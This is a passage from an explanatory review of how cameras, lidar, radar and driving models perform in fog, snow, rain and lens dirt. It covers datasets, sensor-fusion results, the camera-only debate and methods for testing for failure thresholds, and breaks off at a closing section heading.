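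## Recordings of real bad weather, and what cameras, lidar and radar still detect in it

Recordings of real bad weather are hard to collect because the worst conditions are rare. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, cite an estimate that thick fog occurs during only 0.01 per cent of typical driving in North America. They drove a car with cameras, lidar and radar for 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland and recorded 1.4 million frames. Annotators labelled about one frame in a hundred, giving 5,500 in clear weather, 4,000 in snow or rain, 1,000 in light fog and 1,000 in dense fog. They classed fog as dense when visibility was less than about 100 metres.

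### Labelling what the annotator cannot see

Images of real fog, unlike those with artificial fog, have no fog-free copy to take the labels from. The annotator looks at the same washed-out image as the detector, so a car too faint for both is never labelled. Suppose ten cars stand in a foggy street and three of them are invisible in the image. A detector that finds six has found 60 per cent of the cars, but its recorded recall is six out of seven, or 86 per cent. Real recordings can therefore understate the harm fog does, while artificial ones are biased towards overstating it.

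To help annotators label images taken in poor conditions, *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) pairs images of Swiss roads in fog, rain, snow or darkness with images taken at the same GPS positions on clear days. The annotators first labelled only what they could identify beyond doubt in the bad image. They then used the clear image and the surrounding video to fill in the gaps and correct mistakes. A mask records every pixel whose label changed in this second step, so researchers can tell which regions a person could not make out from the bad image alone. Labelling each of the 4,006 images took 3.3 hours on average. The clear image helps most with roads, buildings and signs, which are there on both days. People and moving cars differ between the two drives, so the annotators had to rely on the video to label them.

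Another sensor can also supply the labels. Paek, Kong and Wijaya (2022), in *K-Radar*, recorded 35,000 frames in South Korea, many of them in the province with the country's heaviest snowfall. Their annotators drew boxes around objects in the lidar data instead of the camera image. Where lidar points were missing because of snow or ice, they used the radar picture and dashcam video, and entered a standard height for the type of vehicle. This method finds objects that the main camera missed, but it can bias a comparison of sensors, favoring lidar where the labels follow its points and radar where snow or ice removed those points.

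Recordings made in a fog chamber come with a measured visibility, which road recordings usually lack. Bijelic and colleagues recorded staged scenes in a fog chamber at visibilities of 30, 40 and 50 metres, under day and night lighting, and labelled 1,500 frames. Such scenes are small and artificial, but researchers still depend on them. *Fog-FWL* (2026), published in November, is a dataset for recovering objects hidden by fog. Its real measurements all come from artificial fog, and were made with lidar that stores the whole curve of returning light, whereas ordinary lidar keeps only one or two echoes. Its detection scores have not yet been published.

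*Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) describes more systematic road recordings, made with a five-camera test car. The car covered four kinds of route, each in fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and darkness, and one of them in ordinary light as well, for a total of 25 scenarios. A large pretrained network helps label the recordings, but it may miss the same faint objects as a detector trained on its labels.

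### Clear-weather training and real images

ACDC gives the clearest real-world evidence on what training contributes. Sakaridis and colleagues tested networks that assign a class to every pixel and scored them by mean IoU. Some had learned only from Cityscapes, which shows German streets by day in good weather, and others from 1,600 ACDC images of all four conditions:

| Network | Trained on | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
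|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| DeepLabv3+ | ACDC | 69.1 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 69.6 |
| HRNet | Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| HRNet | ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |

HRNet scores 80.4 on Cityscapes. Training on ACDC raised its score across all four ACDC conditions from 35.3 to 75.0, so most of the information it needed was present in the degraded images. When trained on both datasets, it scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, so its clear-weather score did not fall. These results agree with *FogDrive*, where most of the loss in light and moderate artificial fog came from distribution shift. The ACDC figures somewhat overstate the effect of weather, because the ACDC-trained networks also adapted to Swiss streets and a different camera.

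Training helped less with small objects. A version of DeepLabv3+ trained on foggy images scored 53.5 for people in fog, while versions trained on snow and rain scored 78.2 and 70.8 for people in those conditions. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute the weaker result in fog to the loss of contrast combined with the few pixels that a distant person covers. These networks are now at least five years old, so their scores are out of date, but this explanation does not depend on a network's age.

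### Camera, lidar and radar in the same fog

Bijelic and colleagues trained detectors of one basic design on clear-weather recordings only and tested them in all conditions. The table gives their AP for cars of moderate difficulty:

| Input | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Lidar | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Radar | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
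| All sensors, combined at the input | 76.6 | 78.2 | 69.2 | 73.7 |
| All sensors, combined just before the output | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
| All sensors, weighted by information content | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

The camera scored higher in dense fog than in clear air. Fog does not help a camera, so the foggy scenes must have been easier. Bijelic and colleagues point out that traffic thins out in bad weather and fewer cars are hidden behind others. Missing labels for distant cars may have raised the score further. Comparisons along a row therefore mix the effects of weather and traffic. Within a column, all the sensors were tested on the same cars, and in dense fog the camera scored three times as high as the lidar.

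Fog droplets caused the lidar's loss. In the chamber, with visibility below 50 metres, they returned so much light that the lidar could register nothing beyond about 25 metres. Training the detector better cannot make up for this, because the recording contains no echoes from farther away.

However, these detectors draw boxes in the camera's image, so a network can score well by finding a car without knowing how far away it is. This format favors a camera over a radar that doesn't measure height.

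### Snow in the air and snow on the cover

Paek and colleagues compared a radar-based and a lidar-based detector of similar structure on K-Radar. They trained both on all kinds of weather and scored how well each located saloon cars on a map seen from above. A detection counted if its box overlapped the true one by at least 30 per cent:

| Sensor | Clear | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Light snow | Heavy snow |
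|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 58.5 | 76.2 | 58.4 | 60.3 | 57.6 | 56.6 |
| Lidar | 56.6 | 52.0 | 57.8 | 23.1 | 51.6 | 30.8 |

The lidar still worked adequately in rain and light snow, but its score fell by more than half in sleet and by nearly half in heavy snow. Paek and colleagues attribute both drops to buildup on the sensor's cover. Raindrops slid off, but sleet froze on it, and after five minutes of driving in heavy snow a thick layer covered the front of the car, including the camera lens, the lidar and the radar. The radar waves passed through the snow that had blocked the laser light. The radar's high score in fog is probably due to the location, since all six foggy recordings come from daytime drives on mountain roads or the side of the road.

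*Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, October 2026) suggests that falling snow by itself may do little to stop lidar from detecting cars. Yang and Bos labelled 30,104 cars in lidar recordings from northern Michigan, where snowflakes accounted for up to 28 per cent of the points. Five detectors trained in clear weather all scored higher in frames with more snowflakes. Removing the flakes with software raised scores by an average of 6.7 per cent, so the flakes did some harm, but scores were still higher in heavier snow. Cars in the snowiest frames returned more points, and whether a detector found a car depended largely on its distance and the number of points it returned. Yang and Bos suggest that snow lying on a car makes it larger and less mirror-like to a laser, but they have not tested this.

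The two findings are compatible, because K-Radar's lidar failed due to snow on its cover, while Yang and Bos counted flakes in the air. Their count is not a snowfall rate, and a lidar with a blocked cover would detect fewer flakes as well as fewer cars. Their result is still a reason for caution about any table that sorts scores by weather, including those above. They also mention an earlier study that merged four datasets recorded with different lidars and reported losses of up to 50 per cent in heavy snow. The change of sensor could account for part of that loss.

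None of these datasets reports spray from other vehicles, or mud on a sensor cover, as a separate condition. Spray behind a lorry forms a dense cloud at about the height of a car, which a lidar may register as an obstacle. These recordings do not show how often that happens.

### What radar loses

Radar's scores stay steady in bad weather, but they are low even in clear air, where the radar used by Bijelic and colleagues had an AP of 8.5. Several limits of that radar help explain the low score. It could only separate directions at least one degree apart, which is 0.9 metres at a distance of 50 metres and 1.7 metres, about the width of a car, at 100 metres. It also reported at most 100 reflections at a time and did not measure height.

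K-Radar uses a newer kind of radar, often called 4D radar, which measures height as well as distance, direction and speed. It still measures direction only in steps of one degree. When Paek and colleagues removed the height information, the score for locating cars fell from 58.4 to 50.7. They also gave the network the full radar measurements, whereas many production radars pass on only a short list of strong reflections. The full measurements took up 12 terabytes, compared with 0.6 for the lidar data, and covered only the view ahead.

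Adding lidar to cameras and radar can improve detection, even in bad weather. *RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) tested a camera-and-radar detector on K-Radar under a stricter rule requiring 50 per cent overlap. Adding lidar raised its score from 41.5 to 66.4 over all conditions, from 40.0 to 67.1 in rain, and from 40.4 to 49.1 in heavy snow.

### When one sensor drags down the rest

Combining sensors can make detection worse. In Bijelic and colleagues' dense-fog tests, the two simple ways of combining all sensors scored 69.2 and 68.5, about nine points below the camera alone. The networks had learned in clear weather that a car in the image also appears in the lidar data, so they still relied on that data in fog, where it was largely empty or false.

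Their better detector measures the entropy of each sensor's data, meaning how varied the data is, in every small patch. The network gives a sensor more weight where its entropy is higher, so a patch with edges counts for more than a blank patch of fog. During training, the researchers switched off sensors at random so that the network could not depend on any one of them. Although its training data contained no fog, the detector beat the camera alone in every condition. It also had a gated camera, which emits infrared flashes and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns. This excludes much of the glow from nearer fog, but few cars have such a camera.

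On K-Radar the weak partner was often the camera. Park and colleagues sorted the recordings by the state of the camera image: unobstructed in 21, partly covered in 28 and so fully covered in nine that no object was visible. They then added a camera to two detectors that already combined lidar and radar:

| Detector | Clear image | Partly covered | Fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
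| L4DR with camera | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR with weighted camera | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF with camera | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF with weighted camera | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

3D-LRF lost a third of its score when its camera was fully covered, although its lidar and radar data had not changed. In the weighted versions, the network estimates how reliable each part of the image is and reduces the influence of the poor parts. It learns this from a rough label for each image (clear, mixed or fully obstructed) and from how well the image matches the lidar and radar data at the same place. The weighted detectors did about as well with a useless image as with no camera, and better with a partly covered camera. The weighting depended on the labels. When Park and colleagues let L4DR learn the weights from detection errors alone, its overall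 score dropped from 78.6 to 76.4.

Weighting sensors well cannot help when several degrade together. The weighted L4DR scored 82.0 in clear weather but 63.0 in sleet and 60.4 in heavy snow. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (Paek and Kong, 2025) reports the highest overall K-Radar score among these recent detectors, 87.2, for a design built to tolerate the loss of a sensor. Park and colleagues left that design out of their main comparison, so it is unclear which design is better under identical conditions.

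Averages over all cars also hide the effect of distance. *SAMFusion* (2025) combines an ordinary camera, a gated camera, lidar and radar. In snow, it reports detecting pedestrians better than the best method that uses only a camera and lidar, by 13.6 points (20 per cent) at middle distances and 15.6 points (61 per cent) at long range. These figures imply that the camera-and-lidar method scored about 67 at middle distances and 26 at long range, while *SAMFusion* scored about 80 and 41. The relative gain was larger at long range, where a car needs early warning, but even *SAMFusion* detected distant pedestrians unreliably.

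*SAMFusion* did much worse when Park and colleagues adapted it to K-Radar, which has no gated camera. It scored 56.7, while L4DR scored 77.5 with just lidar and radar. The number of sensors is evidently a poor guide to how well a detector works.

### Asking a model what it can observe

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ObsDriveBench*, test vision-language models, which take in images and answer questions in text. They took some 1,300 K-Radar frames, converted the lidar and radar data into pictures seen from above, and wrote more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions. Some ask whether a given sensor shows an object fully, partly or not at all, which sensor shows it best, or whether the sensors agree. Others concern positions, risks and safe paths. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

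| Model | Rating one sensor's view | Choosing the best sensor | Checking agreement | Locating the risk | Choosing a cautious action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 19.4 | 59.4 | 53.3 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.5 | 27.7 | 82.4 | 68.3 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3VL-32B | 34.2 | 44.1 | 60.7 | 60.1 | 99.8 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 26.5 | 56.8 | 99.6 |
| ObsDrive | 66.3 | 46.6 | 81.0 | 61.3 | 99.4 |

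The models nearly always chose the cautious action but often could not tell what each sensor showed. GPT-5 and Gemini picked the best of three sensors less often than random guessing would, which is right about a third of the time. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the need for caution but not what is dangerous. The high caution scores may not show even that, since a model that always picked the most cautious option would also score well. Alpamayo 1.5, Nvidia's driving model, scored so far below guessing on the sensor questions that it may have had trouble with the question format. Yan and colleagues trained their own model, ObsDrive, on the benchmark's training questions.

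Yan and colleagues also report that bad weather clearly lowers models' scores for rating a sensor's view, but their figures do not show this for the two best-known models. GPT-5 scored 39.6 in clear weather and 53.6 in sleet, and Gemini scored 56.2 in clear weather and 57.4 in fog. The same table lists identical weather scores for two other models, so at least one of those rows must be wrong.

The answer key may also favour Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two language models drafted the ratings of what each sensor showed, and Gemini revised them before people checked the questions. Gemini then came first among the models that had not been trained on the benchmark, perhaps partly because its answers were compared with its own judgements. Qwen3VL-32B, one of the two drafting models, showed no such advantage and scored only 34.2.

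Three models had slightly higher average scores with all three sensors than with the camera alone. The gains were 4.5, 1.8 and 0.7 points on questions about positions, and between 0.1 and 1.6 points on questions about risk.

### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla relies on cameras alone, arguing that people drive by sight on roads designed for eyes, so cameras and a good enough neural network should be able to do the same. Elon Musk has also argued that additional sensors make a car less safe, asking in an August 2025 post which should take precedence when lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras. Cameras are also cheap, so Tesla can fit them to every car it sells and collect data on rare situations from millions of customers.

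Companies that use several types of sensor, such as Waymo, argue that cameras, lidar and radar fail for different reasons, so one can compensate when another fails. Lidar and radar also measure distance directly, while a camera-based system infers it from the image.

The recordings support the first part of Tesla's case. In Bijelic and colleagues' dense-fog recordings, the camera was by far the best single sensor, and ACDC shows that a network can learn to interpret most of what a degraded image contains. But the comparison with human sight holds only while the camera gets a usable image. In nine of K-Radar's 58 recordings, the image showed no objects, and L4DR still scored 59.0 with lidar and radar. K-Radar's cameras were mounted outside the car without wipers, so these recordings are more relevant to a Tesla's exposed side and rear cameras than to the forward ones behind the windscreen.

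Musk's point about conflicting sensors is also correct for simple designs, as the losses in fog and with a covered camera show. In the K-Radar tests, however, the misleading data came from the camera, not the lidar or radar. In both studies, a network that weighted its sensors by their condition largely avoided the problem, so conflict is a reason to combine sensors carefully and only a weak reason to remove them.

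The argument about fleet data is numerically plausible. If the 3.2 million cars in NHTSA's investigation each covered 1,000 km a month and met thick fog for 0.01 per cent of that distance, they would drive about 320,000 km in thick fog every month, 32 times the total distance Bijelic and colleagues drove. But someone still has to label what the cameras missed. Later frames can help, because a car that was invisible at 80 metres may be clearly visible at 20 metres, but they do not reveal an object that never became visible.

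Lidar and radar can fail independently. In K-Radar's sleet recordings, the lidar lost most of its detection score and the radar lost none. But sensор failures are only partly independent, because the same snow covers every sensor on the front of a car. If a camera and a radar each miss one object in 100 for unrelated reasons, both miss the same object once in 10,000 cases. If the radar also misses a tenth of the objects the camera misses, the figure rises to about one in 1,000. Park and colleagues found a large gain from adding lidar to a camera and radar, which shows the advantage of measuring distance directly, but they did not test a detector that used a camera alone.

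These recordings cannot show whether a camera-only car is safe enough, or whether its lower cost would save more lives by putting the technology into more cars. The networks tested on them are research models, not Tesla's, and a detection score does not show how a car would have braked. The scores also do not measure whether Tesla's cars detect that their view is poor, which is NHTSA's question. A fair test would train a camera-only network and a multi-sensor network on the same amount of bad-weather data, then compare them at each distance in fog of measured visibility. The true position of every road user would come from satellite positioning, not from any of the sensors under test.

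## Tests of whole driving models and the search for the point of failure

A detection score counts every missed object equally, but most misses have no effect on the drive. Suppose a car follows another at 100 km/h with a gap of 28 metres, and its detector processes ten images a second. If for ten seconds the detector misses a car parked in a side street, that counts as 100 misses but does not change the drive. Losing the lead vehicle for one second counts as only ten misses. But if the lead vehicle brakes hard at the start of that second, the car behind brakes a second late. Even with equally good brakes, it travels 28 metres farther than the lead vehicle before it stops, which uses up the whole gap.

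To measure the effect on driving, researchers test the whole model, from the sensor data to the planned path.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the model receives images from a recorded drive and plans a path, which the tester compares with the path the human driver took. The next image comes from the recording, whatever the model planned. The usual measure is the average displacement error, the mean distance between the planned and the recorded position at the same moment:

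ADE = (1/T) · Σ_t ‖p̂_t − p_t‖

Here p̂_t is the planned position at time step t, p_t is the recorded one, and T is the number of steps. Open-loop tests are cheap to run and use real images, but they penalise sensible alternatives, such as giving a cyclist more room than the recorded driver did. They also don't show the consequences of a mistake. For example, a model that steers 20 centimetres towards the kerb still gets its next image from the middle of the lane.

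In a closed-loop test, usually in a simulator, the model's actions determine which images it receives next. Small errors can then accumulate until the car leaves the road. The model can also recover from an error. For example, it may miss a pedestrian at 60 metres but detect them at 30 metres and still stop. An open-loop test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it would be on the road. However, simulated images differ from real ones, so testing in a simulator adds its own distribution shift.

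### Comparing the steering in two kinds of weather

A tester often does not know the correct steering angle for an image. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking a relation between two outputs. The tester runs the model on a clear image, then on the same image with fog or rain added and the road unchanged. If the steering angle changes by more than a set tolerance, the test has found a fault.

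*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to networks that steered from camera images alone and came from a public competition. It changed the images' brightness and contrast, blurred them, added fog and rain, and found thousands of steering errors. The tolerance depended on each network's usual error on unaltered images, so a less accurate network could deviate further before the test counted a failure. *DeepRoad* (Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replaced the simple image filters with a trained image generator that turned sunny roads into rainy or snowy ones. Both tested small networks now only of historical interest, but the method applies to any model.

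The relation suits steering better than speed, since a careful driver slows down in fog. For speed, a tester can instead require that the planned speed in fog be no higher than in clear air. Metamorphic testing also misses mistakes that a model makes in both kinds of weather, such as steering towards the kerb.

### Looking for the mildest fog that causes a failure

A severity sweep runs the same scene at regular steps of fog, dirt or darkness and records each result. Bisection, which Hefny and colleagues used on a mapping program, needs fewer runs. It starts with one level that the model passes and one that it fails, tests the level halfway between, and repeats this on the half in which the result changes.

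Suppose a driving model stops safely behind a stationary car when visibility is 340 metres and hits it when visibility is 20 metres. The tester wants the limit to within 10 metres:

| Run | Visibility tested | Result | Limit lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 m | stops | 20 and 180 m |
| 2 | 100 m | hits | 100 and 180 m |
| 3 | 140 m | hits | 140 and 180 m |
| 4 | 160 m | stops | 140 and 160 m |
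| 5 | 150 m | hits | 150 and 160 m |

A sweep in steps of 10 metres would have needed 31 runs.

The method assumes that a model which fails in some fog also fails in all denser fog. Suppose that the same model also hits the car at visibilities from 220 to 260 metres. In that range the fog is thick enough to delay detection of the car, but too thin for the software to recognise the fog and slow down. Below 220 metres the model does slow down, and it avoids the car despite detecting it late, until visibility falls to about 150 metres. None of the five runs falls between 220 and 260 metres, so the table stays the same. The tester would therefore report that the model is safe down to 160 metres, although it already fails at 260.

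A coarse sweep before the bisection reduces this risk. Seven runs at intervals of 40 metres would have found the failures at 260 and 220 metres, and the tester could then have bisected every interval where the result changed. The sweep can still miss a range of failure narrower than the interval.

Bisection can also go wrong by chance. If a model fails in three runs out of ten at some visibility, a single run there passes 70 per cent of the time, and the tester then discards the half that contains the failure. Even if the tester does five runs at that level, all five will pass about one time in six.

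### Simulation search, fault injection and ISO 21448

A real failure usually depends on several conditions at once, such as the fog, the height of the sun, the colour of the lead vehicle and how hard it brakes. Five conditions with ten settings each give 100,000 combinations, which would take 69 days to test at one minute per run. Simulation search tests only a small fraction of them. It runs a few combinations, measures how close each came to a crash, for example by the smallest gap between the vehicles, and uses the results to choose the next ones. The search is good at finding failures but doesn't estimate how often they happen on the road, because it is designed to look for unusual combinations. Some failures may also come from errors in the simulator.

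Fault injection means deliberately corrupting sensor data or software and recording how the rest of the system responds. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, November 2026) lists earlier tools for this. One of them, DriveFI, searches for the faults that most affect safety, and another, CarFASE, adds faults such as changed brightness to simulated drives. None of these tools follows a common classification of faults across cameras, lidar and radar.

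Possenti and colleagues propose classifying faults by origin into five categories: hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. The combined category includes condensation on a broken lens, and fog together with a slight misalignment between camera and lidar. Their free toolkit has 94 routines, 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar, each with four severity levels. It can apply a fault to consecutive frames, and it labels each frame with the fault's type and severity. They demonstrate the toolkit with example images but do not measure how any driving model performs with it.

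Two safety standards divide up the problems that such tests find. ISO 26262 covers hazards from components that malfunction. ISO 21448 (2022), often called SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. The circumstance that sets off such a hazard is called a triggering condition. Under Possenti and colleagues' scheme, a cracked lens falls under ISO 26262 and fog under ISO 21448. The lapses that NHTSA alleges in Tesla's system would also fall under ISO 21448.

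ISO 21448 asks developers to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and to look for unknown ones. "Fog" is too vague a triggering condition to act on. A sweep or a bisection can replace it with a specific threshold, such as visibility below 260 metres at 100 km/h, and the developer can then improve the system or exclude those conditions from its operational design domain. Simulation search and fault injection mainly help find conditions that nobody has thought of.

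### Alpamayo R1 in fog, noise and darkness

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that takes in camera images, can produce text about the scene, and outputs a driving path. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter VLA from Nvidia, where they both work. The model writes a short explanation, for example that it is slowing because the vehicle ahead is braking, and plans 64 positions, called waypoints, over the next 6.4 seconds.

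They ran the model on 1,996 recorded driving scenes, first with clean images and then with eight perturbations applied to all cameras. These were random noise at four strengths, darker and brighter images, and two densities of fog, which they equate with visibilities of about 500 and 100 metres. The test was open-loop. They counted an explanation as changed if even one word differed:

| Perturbation | Mean path error | Explanations changed | Paths moved by more than 5 m |
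|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | | |
| Noise, strength 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Brighter | 2.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Darker | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Noise, strength 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Noise, strength 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Noise, strength 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

Heavy fog barely changed the mean path error, yet it moved nearly half of the paths by more than 5 metres. A path can move without ending up further from the recorded one. If the clean path lies 2 metres to the left of the recorded path and the foggy path lies 2 metres to the right, the path has moved by 4 metres but the error is still 2 metres.

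A shift of 5 metres is also smaller than it sounds. Priyadershi and Frtunikj define the shift between two paths as the square root of the summed squares of the distances between them at all 64 waypoints. If every waypoint moves by the same distance, a shift of 5 metres means that each one moves 5 divided by √64, or about 0.6 metres. The paper's results confirm that the shift is not an average per waypoint. Two paths that each lie about 2 metres from the recorded one, on average, can be at most about 4.1 metres apart on average, but the mean shift over all tests was 10.2 metres.

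Planned paths usually diverge gradually. If the distance between them grows evenly, a shift of "5 metres" means they are 1.1 metres apart after 6.4 seconds. A difference of 0.6 km/h in planned speed is enough to cause this gap, which is well below the width of one lane. Priyadershi and Frtunikj write that shifts above the "5 metre" threshold could carry a car across several lanes at motorway speed, but that applies only to some of the larger shifts.

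### How much of the change is chance

The two mildest perturbations, weak noise and light fog, are physically quite different, but each moved about 18 per cent of the paths and changed 17 to 18 per cent of the explanations. This similarity could mean that any change to the image, however small, alters at least roughly this share of the outputs because of random variation in the model.

Alpamayo R1 picks each word partly at random, according to probabilities it calculates from the images. Priyadershi and Frtunikj use the same sequence of random numbers in every run and conclude that this sampling does not contribute to the changes. Their method makes a run repeatable, but it does not remove the effect of chance. Suppose the model writes "keep" when a random number is below 0.62 and "slow" otherwise. If the number is 0.615, the model writes "keep", but invisible noise that lowers the threshold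 to 0.61 changes the word to "slow", and every later word may change too.

A researcher could measure the floor by changing the images by an amount far too small to matter and counting how many explanations and paths still change. Running the clean images again with different random numbers would show how much the model's answers vary when the images stay the same. The paper reports neither test, so a floor near 18 per cent is plausible but unproven. If it exists, heavy fog accounts for about 29 percentage points of the moved paths rather than 47.

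Two other results in the paper suggest that chance plays a part. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tried six standard image filters as a defence, and none produced a statistically significant improvement. The filters reduced the largest shifts by 9.8 metres and increased the smallest by 7.9 metres. The researchers attribute the increase to a distribution shift caused by smoothing. But when a measurement is partly random, cases selected for their extreme values tend to fall closer to the average when measured again, which would produce the same pattern.

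The mean error is also not reliable to two decimal places. For noise of strength 30, the paper reports 2.07 metres in one comparison and 1.97 metres in another, which is lower than the error with clean images. The paper does not explain this difference, which is as large as the whole effect of heavy fog. A statistical test did find the increase in heavy fog unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), so a small effect probably exists.

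### Explanations as a warning signal

Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose using the explanations to monitor the model. On their measure, the path moved by an average of 4.1 metres when a perturbation left the explanation unchanged and 21.8 metres, equivalent to 2.7 metres at every waypoint, when the explanation changed. In one example with strong noise, "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead" became "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention". The model had lost track of the lead vehicle, but its wording was as confident as before.

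The reported correlation of 0.99 between changed explanations and path shifts comes from only eight averages, one for each perturbation, and both quantities rise with the strength of the perturbation. For individual scenes the correlation was 0.53, which accounts for 28 per cent of the variation. In heavy fog, an alarm that sounds whenever the explanation changes would have caught about 570 of the 940 paths that moved by more than 5 metres. It would have missed the rest and sounded falsely in about 110 scenes where the path moved less. With the strongest noise, the false alarm rate among unaffected scenes rose from 10 to 27 per cent.

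The alarm needs a clean version of the same scene for comparison, which a car in fog does not have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next, or training a small network to recognise unreliable ones, but they have not tested either idea. Explanations also change for good reasons, such as when the car ahead turns onto another road, and the alarm would have to distinguish these changes from lapses. The model took 8 to 15 seconds per planning step on a data-centre processor, which is far too slow for use in a car.

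Alpamayo R1's path error was 11.8 per cent lower on average when it wrote an explanation than when the researchers cut its text to a single token, roughly one word. Writing may help the model plan, or the cut may have put it in a situation it had not been trained for.

The effect of perturbations also depended on the type of scene. With clean images, the model's error was lowest when it was following another vehicle, at 1.75 metres, but perturbations raised that error by up to 0.34 metres. Only scenes with stop signals had a larger increase, of up to 0.36 metres. In both situations, a driver relies on one object staying in view.

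### Losses that do not follow the severity level

Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, tested seven driving models on 5,689 frames from nuScenes with six kinds of artificial degradation at three levels. This was also an open-loop test, with the path error averaged over three seconds. Their own model, RoboDriveVLM, uses cameras, lidar and radar. DriveVLM and OpenEMMA are camera-based models by other groups, which Liao and colleagues rebuilt on the same language model as their own. These are some of the path errors in metres:

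| Model and condition | Clean | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM, rain | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| DriveVLM, fog | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| DriveVLM, too bright | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| OpenEMMA, rain | 0.95 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| RoboDriveVLM, rain | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| RoboDriveVLM, darkness | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only, darkness | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

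For the rebuilt DriveVLM, mild rain was at least as harmful as heavy rain. The share of planned paths that collided with another road user's recorded position was similar in both, at 0.44 per cent in mild rain and 0.48 in heavy rain, compared with 0.29 with clean images. A developer who tested this model only in heavy rain and assumed that milder rain was harmless would have been wrong. However, the rain levels in the images have no physical unit, so the "mild" setting may already correspond to substantial rain.

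OpenEMMA's error shows a similar step, but rain is probably not the cause. The error also rose to between 1.06 and 1.10 metres when Liao and colleagues left the images clean and altered only the text instructions. Almost any change to the input seems to have had the same effect, unless the clean result came from a slightly different set-up. OpenEMMA also receives the car's speed and curvature over the past five seconds, so it can plan a plausible path with little information from the image.

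RoboDriveVLM's error hardly changed at the first two levels of darkness but more than doubled at the third. Liao and colleagues left the lidar data unaltered in these tests, yet at the third level the full model did no better than the version that used only cameras. Simple combinations of sensors failed similarly in Bijelic and colleagues' recordings of dense fog.

The path error can also understate a change in risk, because the same deviation is more dangerous beside a parked lorry than on an empty road. In artificial fog, the path error of UniAD, an older camera-based model without a language component, rose by about a quarter, from 0.66 to 0.81 metres. Its collision rate rose more than fourfold, from 0.13 to 0.56 per cent.

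### Fingerprints, frost and mud on the lens

*PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, June 2026) tested driving models with simulated dirt and frost on the lens. It overlaid transparent pictures of fingerprints, handprints, frost and mud, captured with a real camera, on images from NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark of recorded drives. NAVSIM-v2 is between an open-loop and a closed-loop test. It scores a planned path first on real images, then on artificial images that show the scene from slightly different positions. The overall score combines collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights, progress and comfort, and higher is better.

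Yeon and colleagues compared GTRS-Dense, an existing driving model, with a version to which they had added their own module, PriorEye. The module looks up older street-level photographs of the next 100 metres of the route, so that the model has a view of the road that today's dirt cannot affect:

| Model | Clean | Fingerprints | Handprints | Frost | Mild mud | Heavy mud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
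| GTRS-Dense | 44.9 | 40.0 | 40.3 | 34.6 | 42.3 | 21.0 |
| GTRS-Dense with PriorEye | 48.6 | 45.1 | 45.4 | 38.1 | 47.9 | 32.8 |

Fingerprints lowered GTRS-Dense's score by 11 per cent, about twice as much as mild mud did. Evidently, a thin smear over much of the picture can do more harm than a few opaque spots. A driver looking at the camera would be more likely to clean off the mud, however. Dirt made little difference in AAA's windscreen test, which used spots and no smears.

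The photographs helped most in heavy mud, where they reduced the loss from 53 to 32 per cent. In frost, the loss was nearly the same with and without them. The photographs can show a stop sign, a bend or a crossing that the camera has missed, but not the car ahead or a person who is crossing now. The results with dirt are overall scores, so it is unclear whether the module prevented collisions or mainly kept the car in its lane. With a clean lens, wrong photographs did little harm. When Yeon and colleagues supplied photographs from a place 500 metres away, the model scored 45.3, slightly more than GTRS-Dense alone.

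### Closed-loop driving with one damaged sensor

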